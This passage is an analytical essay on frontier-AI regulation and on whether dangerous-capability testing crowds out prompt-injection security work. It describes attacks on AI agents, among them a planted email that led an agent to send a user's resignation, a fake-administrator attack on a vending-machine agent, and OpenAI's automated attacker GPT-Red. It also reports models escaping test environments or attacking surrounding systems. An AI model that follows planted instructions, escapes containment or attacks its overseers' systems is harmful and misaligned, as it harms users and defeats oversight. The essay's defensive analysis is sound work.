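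SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate for release, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

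A prompt injection could in theory cause such an incident. If one poisoned web page made assistants steal $5,000 from each victim, losses would exceed $1 billion once there were more than 200,000 victims.

SB 53 doesn't give the state power to approve or block a release. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish the required documents, report a serious incident or follow its own framework. The last of these matters most for the balance between the two kinds of testing, because a promise about weapons testing becomes legally enforceable once a company puts it in its framework, while a target for prompt injection in a blog post does not. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against adding new promises to the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already separate legal compliance from their broader policies. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in separate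 documents, and OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework, which can use different definitions of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, which has no such ban. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

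Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits may well influence where companies put their effort more than a duty to publish does, since a company will want good records on whatever auditors examine. Like the other two laws, SB 315 addresses frontier risk and doesn't set a pass mark for prompt injection.

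State officials can also act after an incident. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 cases in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards, according to a report in EconoTimes. The lawsuit concerns the security of tests, and it gives OpenAI a strong reason to spend more on containment, which was the weak point in the summer's incidents.

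### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

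On paper, this is the strictest of the rules about catastrophic risk. A signatory must not proceed with a release while the risk exceeds its criteria for what is acceptable. Its options then include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines since August 2026. But each company writes its own criteria, so two companies could get the same test result and reach different decisions.

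Safeguards must also withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and signatories must protect their models' weights. The code sets no limit on how often prompt injection may succeed. A developer would have to consider the risk of an agent being hijacked if that could create one of the systemic risks, for instance by letting an attacker use a strong model against a power grid.

OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices meet both California's law and this code. One set of evaluations can probably satisfy much of both, so counting the laws would overstate the extra testing they cause.

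### Rules that protect users

Governments regulate part of product security through older and broader laws rather than through the laws about frontier models.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to resist outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, which describes prompt injection quite well, though the article never uses the term. It requires an "appropriate" level of security but gives no figure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The duties would not normally cover an assistant that summarises mail, because that is not a high-risk use.

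The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including coding agents that people install. Services that run entirely on the web mostly fall outside it. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give officials an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product.

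Every current assistant has a known weakness to planted instructions. If regulators counted that general weakness as a known exploitable vulnerability under the first of these duties, companies could not legally sell any of these products. Regulators will more likely look at particular routes of attack that engineers can fix, such as the faulty filter for outgoing links in EchoLeak.

European data protection law also applies when an assistant leaks personal data. It requires appropriate security, and violations can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that connects an assistant to its customers' records therefore has a legal reason to test for prompt injection, even if the model developer's safety policy gives the developer no reason to do so.

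American guidance is voluntary. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed, published advice on testing for agent hijacking, but developers face no penalty for ignoring it. Its staff and partners attacked an agent running on an older Claude model. The best existing attack had an 11% success rate, and their new attacks raised that to 81%. Allowing 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute recommended that testers keep adapting their attacks and report results by task, because a wrongly sent email and a stolen database are very different outcomes.

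OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments go further and require developers, the services that host models, the organisations that deploy them and even users to secure the systems they control. Such a law would cover products as well as models. It would also spread responsibility well beyond OpenAI, so the company has some interest in proposing it.

| Rule | Catastrophic risk | Theft of model weights | Product security |
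|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Safeguards at each threshold, with promised delay in two situations | Stronger protection as capability rises | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Safeguards before release and, for Critical models, during development | Security controls from High upwards | Jailbreaks |
| Google's framework (September 2025) | An approved safety case before general release | A recommended security level for each threshold | Jailbreaks |
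| California's SB 53 | A published framework and incident reports | A published description of protections | No specific duty |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | No release while the risk is unacceptable | Required protections | Jailbreaks, where they affect a systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Not covered | Not covered | Resistance to outside manipulation, with no figure |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not covered | Not covered | No known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale |

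### Could a rule set a pass mark?

A legal limit on attack success rates would be hard to apply. Claude Opus 4.8's published rates ran from 0.08% to 31.5%, so the model would have passed or failed a 1% limit depending on the test and the safeguards. A workable rule would have to specify the attack surface, the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the safeguards, and regulators would need to update it as attackers learned. It would also have to set a minimum level of performance on useful work.

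But this doesn't justify having no rule. The thresholds for catastrophic risk aren't simple numbers either. Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests and lists of controls, and now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument for safety. A policy could require a similar argument before an assistant gets access to private files, strangers' messages and the open web at the same time. The company would have to explain who might attack, how far the damage could spread and why its protections would hold.

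### Does a required test displace an optional one?

Rules have the most influence when a release date is close, because a company can postpone optional tests until after the release but must finish required ones first. If a team discovers a week before launch that its browser tests need two more weeks, no policy of the kind described above requires the company to delay the launch.

Anthropic has published the best evidence that a rule can displace other work. Its first policy required comprehensive evaluations every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, with an earlier round if the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. Anthropic explains in its list of changes that the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The last round under the old schedule finished three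 days late, and Anthropic believes the extra days improved its results.

The neglected work in that case was also dangerous-capability evaluation. The episode therefore shows that a badly designed rule can lead teams to do required work more often and useful work less well, but not that product security suffered.

In its current policy, Anthropic also says it publishes safety goals partly as a "forcing function" for work that it would otherwise find hard to prioritise and fund, because the work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". If Anthropic is right, its rules may mainly displace product development. Defences against prompt injection need such a rule less where customers already ask for them. Where customers can't judge security, though, neither a formal rule nor customer demand supports those defences.

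A company may also do only the minimum on a required test, since it has little reason to do more once further results can't change its safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI made their progress on prompt injection in 2026 without having to meet any required level.

Suppose a company has ten people testing for dangerous capabilities and ten testing for prompt injection, and a new audit rule creates work for two more on the first team. The company could hire two people, or it could transfer two from the second team, which would then lose a fifth of its staff. The choice depends on whether the company's budget can grow and whether the same people can do both jobs, so we can't predict it from the text of the rule alone.

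The dates of these rules could be used to test whether capability evaluations crowd out security work. If they had been doing so at Anthropic, some of the time freed by the longer interval between evaluations after October 2024 should have gone to securing products. The opposite comparison will be possible in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin. If companies then expand their prompt injection testing and cut back on capability evaluations, the two are probably competing for a fixed budget. If both grow, the new rule has enlarged the budget. Either comparison would depend on companies publishing the hours they spend on each kind of testing, which none of the laws described here requires.

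## Do the two kinds of testing share methods?

If both kinds of testing use the same tools, a company that spends more on one may improve the other at little extra cost, which makes crowding out less likely. The two have a lot in common, especially in cybersecurity. But a good result on one kind of test can't replace a result on the other, and expertise in biological weapons is almost no help in protecting an email inbox.

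### Searching, sampling and grading

Someone measuring a model's hacking skill and someone testing an email assistant for prompt injection both spend much of their time writing an input, running the model, reading what it did and revising the input. The capability evaluator looks for the instructions and software that help the model perform best, while the security tester looks for the planted text that hijacks it most reliably.

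Neither capability evaluations nor security red-teaming can cover every possible input, so a capability score and a red team's best attack are both only lower bounds, the first on what the model can do and the second on how badly the deployment's security can fail. A better method of searching for inputs would improve both kinds of testing.

The formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives the chance that a model solves a hard task at least once in k independent tries. An evaluator who allows only one try will probably miss a skill that appears in 5% of tries, but one who allows 20 will see it at least once about 64% of the time. OpenAI uses the same reasoning to test GPT-6 Astra against multi-turn jailbreaks. The attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help.

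Both kinds of testing also need simulated mailboxes, networks or code repositories, where a model can use tools without hurting anyone, and automated graders, because nobody can read thousands of transcripts. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied one automated method to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt injection had been difficult to automate because attackers have many different goals, and no single grader covers them all. A jailbreak grader can check every answer for serious safety violations, but an injection grader may have to check whether a file reached a stranger, a payment went through, or the assistant just switched to another language.

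### Results before and after safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous capability, its safeguards work only as well as they resist jailbreaks, so the results of capability and security testing need to be read together.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards. It found that companies rarely did both.

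Either result can mislead on its own. If a company reports only that its finished model gave no useful answers in a weapons test, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. If it is refusing, a good jailbreak could make it dangerous again, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. If the company reports only a high score from a test without safeguards, readers don't know how much of that capability a customer could reach.

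Testing a model with its safeguards in place also requires someone to try to get around them, because a model may refuse every plain request for malware but comply when someone disguises the request as fiction. OpenAI did much of this for Astra. It measured Astra's hacking skill with the access it gives to vetted defenders, rather than in the default configuration, and separately used jailbreaks to test the model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers should stop some of the requests that Astra does not refuse, so a test of the complete product would be more useful for judging what a determined customer could obtain.

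The same format suits prompt injection, and Anthropic's browser results already follow it.

### How OpenAI trained an attacker

GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, is the best example of shared methods. It grew out of earlier work on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that could test each draft attack in a simulator and read the browser agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against the attacks it found and strengthened the safeguards around it, though it thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

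*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the newer attacker, also called GPT-Red, learned by self-play, training against a varied group of defending models while they trained against it. Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as finding a fact in some files. The training software chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack before submitting a final version.

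GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack works and obeys the rules. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Both models then update. As the defenders learn to resist familiar attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones.

The rules limit GPT-Red to what a real outsider might control. It can change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's standing instructions. Automated checks reject attacks that break these rules. Using several defenders made the attacks more varied. In preliminary runs with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow style of attack.

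Wallace and colleagues built most of the training environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to improve its models' capabilities. They interrupted an ordinary browsing or coding task and let GPT-Red alter something the defender was about to read. OpenAI can therefore turn new capability tasks into new security tests with fairly little effort.

But these were mostly everyday tasks, not evaluations of weapons or hacking skill. They show that security testers can reuse capability work, but they are weaker evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations. A closer case came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation involved into a test of whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests that simulated the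 original evaluation, while Astra never did. This was an alignment test with no outside attacker, but it reused a dangerous-capability evaluation for a different safety question.

GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks. It tried to steer conversations towards forbidden help, including on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and a grader scored how close each answer came to the most harmful one possible. The same model therefore learned to attack both safeguards against misuse and defences that protect users.

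### What does 84% against 13% mean?

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, which differed from the scenarios in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model.

GPT-Red's special training explains only part of this lead. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without practice, and much better when it could first try drafts on the defender. Special training improved the results further. Real attackers can sometimes practise too, but usually without a company's privileged view of the model.

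Each percentage is also the share of scenarios with a successful attack, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so 84% is not the chance that any one malicious email would work. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real product, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This attack exploited the product as well as the model. Ordinary security reviewers should have asked why a message could establish that its sender was an administrator. *Agents of Chaos* describes the same weakness.

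### Did GPT-Red make GPT-5.6 safer?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became much more resistant to prompt injection. When Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red attack successive models in the contest scenarios, its success rate fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of a set of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected, so the improvement did not come from the model doing less.

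Some of these figures overstate the model's security because GPT-Red helped to train the model that it then attacked. OpenAI's lowest figure, a failure rate of 0.05%, is for direct prompt injections from GPT-Red. That is useful evidence that the training worked, but little evidence of how the model would handle a human attacker with a new idea.

Wallace and colleagues dealt with this problem by keeping some material out of training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all agentic coding. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every category and 89% in the best one. The results show that a much larger share of attacks can get through when the attacks are strong and unfamiliar. The rates don't predict how often everyday attacks succeed, because the tests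 concentrated on attacks that had already worked.

The July results concern prompt injection, so they don't show that the same training made GPT-5.6 harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's later work is better evidence that the two kinds of testing can share tools. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used GPT-Red and other attacking models to write jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and it also extended the GPT-Red approach to prompt injection. Half of the jailbreaks in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. This makes Astra's high refusal rates on these tests more convincing than if all the jailbreaks had come from attackers used to train it.

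### The gaps in GPT-Red's testing

Wallace and colleagues concede that GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The jailbreak gap matters for catastrophic risk because a company that relied on GPT-Red alone would test its safeguards against weapons misuse less thoroughly than its protection of users. OpenAI also still uses human and outside red-teamers.

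The contest exercise also left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product, which makes GPT-Red look more successful than a real attacker would be. But testing this way can also miss flaws, because most of the training rules fix in advance where the attacker can write, while real attackers choose their own route. EchoLeak depended partly on flaws outside the model, which a test limited to persuading the model would not have examined.

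OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, because training gave the model malicious skills. A company that builds a strong attack model to protect its products therefore has to guard that model much as it would guard one with dangerous capabilities.

Progress in capabilities can also help security testers, though it helps outside attackers too. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and expects its attacker models to improve as its general models do.

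### Using hacking skill for defence

A model that scores highly on cyber capability evaluations can also look for flaws in its developer's systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the boundaries of the environments where it trains and tests new ones.

OpenAI has also built such work into a product, Codex Security. *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI's post about its programme for cyber defenders, describes an update to the tool, which incorporates lessons from the company's internal use of its models and from its customers. The post also reports that OpenAI's models have found critical flaws in major browsers and in operating systems such as FreeBSD and Linux, and have written patches for them. The Hacker News (2026), in its coverage of GPT-5.6-Cyber, lists three critical flaws in a popular database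 and, in the core of an operating system, more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges.

Capability evaluations sometimes reveal security flaws. While taking OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, giving engineers information they could use to protect people.

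Most of these examples concern other organisations' software or OpenAI's training systems, so they are only indirect evidence about the security of OpenAI's consumer products. A model with these skills should still be good at finding ordinary bugs in such products, like the flaws that let code run before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted a folder. But finding these bugs does not remove a language model's tendency to follow instructions planted in the text it reads.

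Safeguards against misuse can also get in the way of this work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading AI models had often refused many defenders' requests. Hugging Face had the same difficulty when it investigated the July break-in. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and offers it only to trusted defenders. An evaluation that runs a model without its usual restrictions therefore measures capabilities close to those these defenders get. A high score gives them a reason to use the model, but it is also a reason to add safeguards for everyone else.

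### Where the methods differ

A capability evaluator looks for the model's best performance, often without safeguards, while a security tester looks for the worst result an attacker could cause in the product as customers use it. The security tester therefore keeps the product's filters and permissions in place and gives the attacker only the access an outsider could have. Removing the filters turns the exercise into a test of the model, which may provide little evidence about the product.

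The two kinds of testing also have to be realistic in different ways. A weapons evaluator has to decide whether a plausible answer would help someone in a laboratory. An injection tester has to know which emails the assistant reads, which files it can open and where it can send them. A test environment that gets these permissions wrong can miss a serious flaw even if the attacks are excellent.

Customers therefore can't use a low capability score to judge whether a model is vulnerable to hijacking, because a model needs very little skill to forward a confidential file to a stranger.

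We learn just as little about misuse by the user from high resistance to prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues describe the usual defence as a hierarchy, in which the developer's and user's instructions take priority over text in an email or web page. This protects the office worker from the stranger who wrote to her. If the worker herself asks for malware, the hierarchy gives the model no reason to ignore her unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids the request. Refusal training and the other safeguards against misuse have to handle that case.

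Training against direct prompt injection is partly relevant to both problems, because it teaches the model to follow the developer's rules when a user tries to override them. But a model can obey a rule such as never revealing a password and still know too little about biology to recognise a dangerous request.

| Tool, data or skill | What transfers | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | Testers can plant attacks in existing coding, browsing and office tasks | The permissions and safeguards of a real product, which testers have to add |
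| Automated attackers | Methods of drafting, trying and revising attacks, for both jailbreaks and prompt injections | The goals and training data, which differ between the two |
| Repeated sampling | The software for running many attempts and the statistics for analysing them | The choice of how many attempts a realistic attacker would get |
| Automated graders | The software for reviewing results, and checks on whether an action took place | A check on a leaked file can't judge whether a laboratory protocol would work |
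| Collections of attacks | Old jailbreaks and injections can suggest new styles of attack | Secret weapons questions, and attacks tailored to one product |
| Software security skill | Knowledge of code, networks and permissions helps with both cyber evaluations and product security | This skill does not qualify someone to judge biological risks |
| Biology and chemistry expertise | Specialists can judge whether a jailbreak produced dangerous help | This expertise adds almost nothing to tests of planted emails |

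The overlap is greatest in cybersecurity, where the same engineer might write a hacking evaluation, look for ways out of its test network and review the permissions of an email assistant. Autonomy evaluations can share long coding tasks and simulated tools with tests of coding agents. Biology evaluations share the least, because although a company could reuse the software that runs them, knowing whether a virology protocol would work doesn't help someone spot a faulty link filter.

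## Do the two kinds of testing compete for people, computing power and time?

Shared skills make it easier for capability evaluations both to help product security and to take people away from it. If the same engineer can write a hacking evaluation and review an email assistant's permissions, a company can share work between the two kinds of testing, but it can also move that engineer from one job to the other and leave the first undone.

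Crowding out requires three things. Both kinds of testing must draw on a pool of people, machines or time that can't grow quickly. The people or machines must be able to do either job. And somebody must be doing less of one job in order to do more of the other. If a company can hire another security engineer whenever it needs one, its biology tests don't reduce the security testing its products get. Cancelling the biologists' work also won't make the browser any safer if they could never have tested it.

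### A budget with invented numbers

A small model helps to separate an uneven split from a bad one. All its numbers are invented. A company has 100 staff-weeks for testing before a release, and spends x of them on capability tests and 100 − x on security tests. The harm this averts, in arbitrary units, is

3√x + √(100 − x)

The square roots mean that each extra week helps less than the one before, because testers find the easiest problems first. The 3 means that weeks spent on capability tests avert three times as much harm as the same number spent on security tests.

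At the best split, a little more time would avert the same amount of harm in either kind of testing. Otherwise, the company could avert more harm by moving time from one to the other. Extra time averts harm at a rate of 3/(2√x) per week in capability testing and 1/(2√(100 − x)) per week in security testing. Setting these equal gives 3√(100 − x) = √x, and squaring both sides gives 9(100 − x) = x, so x = 90. The best split is therefore 90 weeks of capability testing and 10 weeks of security testing.

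| Weeks on capability tests | Weeks on security tests | Harm averted (invented units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 28.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 31.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 30.0 |

An uneven split is therefore not necessarily a mistake. In this example, an even split is worse than doing no security testing at all, but that result depends on the made-up figure of 3. If the 3 applied to security tests instead, the best split would be 10 to 90.

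To show that a company is dividing its testing time badly, critics need to know how much harm another week of each kind of testing would avert. If the split is 99 to 1 in favor of dangerous-capability testing, moving one week to security testing would avert 0.41 units of harm and allow only 0.15, so the company should move it. Smaller mistakes would be hard to notice, since a split of 80 to 20 is only 1% worse than the best one.

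If AI systems become more dangerous and the 3 becomes a 4, the best split of the fixed 100 weeks is about 94 to 6, so security testing loses 4 of its 10 weeks. This is crowding out, but in the model it is also the right decision. Proving that crowding out happens is therefore not enough to show that it does more harm than good.

The result changes if the company can hire as many testers as it likes at a constant price. It then adds weeks to each kind of testing until another week isn't worth the cost. Suppose that, at this price, it starts with 90 weeks of capability testing and 10 of security testing. When the 3 becomes a 4, capability testing grows until 4/(2√x) equals the old 3/(2√90), which happens at x = 160. Security testing stays at 10 weeks, so it hasn't been crowded out. Real companies probably fall between these cases, since they can hire, but slowly and at rising cost.

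The answer changes again when some work serves both purposes. Suppose 10 of the original 100 weeks go into tools that both kinds of testers use, such as a simulated office with automated graders. Those weeks count twice, so the company in effect has 110. The best split is then 99 weeks for capability and 11 for security, which the company reaches by spending 10 weeks on the shared tools, 89 on capability tests alone and 1 on security tests alone. An outsider who counted only the specialised work would see a ratio of 89 to 1 and suspect that the company was neglecting security, even though security got more testing than before. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, saves labour in a similar way.

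The model's least realistic assumption is that all security work is interchangeable. Testing in a simulated office can't reveal a faulty link filter in a real product, so one week of testing the product itself might be far too little.

### Who could do either job?

Job advertisements are some of the best public evidence on whether the same people could do both kinds of work. OpenAI mostly hires for them separately. Its Preparedness team, part of its Safety Systems department, measures dangerous capabilities and works on safeguards against extreme threats. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* is for a role that mainly involves building and testing safeguards against serious cyber misuse. The company asks for experience in deep learning and familiarity with training language models, and lists a background in cybersecurity only as "nice to have".

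OpenAI's Security department hires the people who attack products. For the role of *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products*, it wants at least seven years of experience in penetration testing (breaking into systems with permission) or similar work, plus experience with prompt injection. A background in AI or data science is a bonus. The two jobs pay similar base salaries ($380,000 to $500,000 for the first and $347,000 to $490,000 for the second), but someone well suited to one could easily be a poor candidate for the other.

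The Security department also has a team for AI agents, and that team's work includes protecting customers' data, according to OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security*. Because the departments are separate, the head of Preparedness presumably can't just reassign the people who test products. Executives would have to make any trade-off when they set each department's budget and hiring limits.

The separation is incomplete, however. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) advertises a Preparedness job that requires deep knowledge of security and modern computer infrastructure. The person hired would work out how a future AI agent inside OpenAI could compromise the company, and could probably also test OpenAI's products. The base salary is $293,000 to $405,000, which is less than the salary for attacking products, so Preparedness is at least not outbidding the Security department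 for such people.

At Anthropic, one person may do both kinds of work. The job posting *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025, updated August 2026) is for an engineer who would build classifiers to detect misuse and also develop defences against prompt injection. Anthropic says this work contributes directly to its Responsible Scaling Policy commitments. *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) covers work ranging from product vulnerabilities to "emergent risks from advanced AI capabilities", and requires experience with both jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards* is for vulnerability researchers who would work to reduce the risk of criminals using AI to automate their attacks. The same researchers could look for ordinary bugs in Anthropic's own software.

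A manager in Safeguards could therefore shift effort from one kind of work to the other without hiring or transferring anyone. If a weapons classifier had to be ready by a release date, an engineer might put off a week's work on prompt injection. Crowding out is more plausible within Safeguards than between a biologist and a browser engineer, though the Safeguards engineer might reuse the classifier's training software for the delayed prompt injection work.

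Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is separate and belongs to the company's Policy organisation. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* describes a small group focusing in 2026 on self-improving, highly autonomous AI. One sample project has Claude controlling several kinds of robots and other hardware at once. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, an undated post by team member Heaton, links separately to jobs in evaluations for the scaling policy, autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Of these specialists, the cybersecurity researchers would be the most useful to a product team.

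Job advertisements only describe the people a company hopes to hire, and a job that is described broadly can turn out to be narrow. They also don't show how many people already do each kind of work.

### Can the pool grow?

The UK's AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff since the government announced it in November 2023 and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the department responsible for it. A pool of testers can therefore grow a great deal in a few years, though not in the weeks before a release.

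Money is a smaller obstacle for AISI than for its American counterpart. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British government has backed the institute with £360 million, or about $480 million, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure may cover several years, so the annual difference could be smaller than it looks.

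AISI still finds it hard to recruit. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, roughly half the minimum OpenAI offers a researcher on cybersecurity risks. The New York Times reports that many AISI employees turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. The institute's growth therefore depends on finding people who will accept much lower pay, and a larger budget alone would not solve that problem.

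Companies can pay more, but experienced specialists are still scarce. Heaton writes that his team has a lot of work and needs people as soon as possible. Recruiters often write this, so it is only weak evidence of a shortage. If several companies raise pay for the same few vulnerability researchers, each may fill its vacancies, but the total number of researchers won't rise until others learn the job.

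Government institutes meet the conditions for competition more fully than companies do, because they have a limited staff and a single leadership that decides what to test. Evaluators "do not have unlimited finances, people and time" and have to set priorities, according to a summary of a discussion among evaluators published by AISI. AISI mainly works on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, so much of this competition is between different catastrophic risks. But it also helped build the prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic now uses. In principle, its leaders could have assigned some of the staff on that project to a weapons evaluation, or the reverse.

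Funders can also shift money from one kind of work to another, even when specialists can't switch jobs. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne describes AI safety as a problem of allocating scarce researchers and grants, and evaluations as a way to direct them. Mayne criticises hype and "scary demos" in this context. If a dramatic demonstration persuaded a foundation with a fixed budget to pay for more biology tests, less money would be left for product security. But an alarming video of an assistant handing over a user's private files could just as well move money towards product security.

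### What the tests cost

Computing power is easier to reassign than people, because the same chips can run a virology test one day and a prompt injection test the next. The two kinds of testing compete for computing power only if together they need more than is available.

Dangerous-capability evaluations need more and more computing power. *Optimal stopping* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that some now require hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster releases leave less time to run them. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which AISI cautioned that testing with less computing power can make a model look less capable than it is.

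AISI points out that, at that scale, each unnecessary step has an "opportunity cost". It released a tool called optstop, which stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. For example, if a model has solved a task in all of its first 50 attempts, another 50 will probably change the estimate very little. The saved tokens could go to harder tasks or a different kind of test.

Thorough prompt injection tests can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's coding test with an adaptive attacker involved 8,000 attempts. If each used 20,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, the test would use 160 million tokens, close to the scale of the large capability evaluations. A company that serves millions of customers can probably afford both, but a small outside evaluator may be able to run only one test of this size.

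Evaluators also have to replace tests that have become too easy for models. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* explains that the next tests need to resemble real production systems and measure longer attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have likewise both dropped prompt injection tests on which their models scored close to perfect. Both kinds of testing therefore need new environments, and a realistic simulated company network might work for either.

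Some costs can't be shared so easily. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a cyber benchmark, based on serious unpublished software flaws. He estimates in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where Russia and North Korea are also buyers. One flaw would cost more than the most OpenAI could have paid for the first six reports in its Safety Bug Bounty combined.

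That comparison shows how much product testing the same money could buy, but not that anyone had to choose between product testing and a cyber evaluation. EquiStamp's client was paying for a cyber evaluation, and if it had decided against one, the money might have gone to prompt injection tests, gone to training the next model or stayed unspent. To establish crowding out, we would need to know what the client would have bought instead.

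### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that companies were giving them much less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days.

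A short deadline makes both kinds of testing harder but doesn't necessarily make them compete. If a biology team and a browser team both have ten days, each can use all ten. They compete only if they share a limited resource, such as an engineer's time or a query quota.

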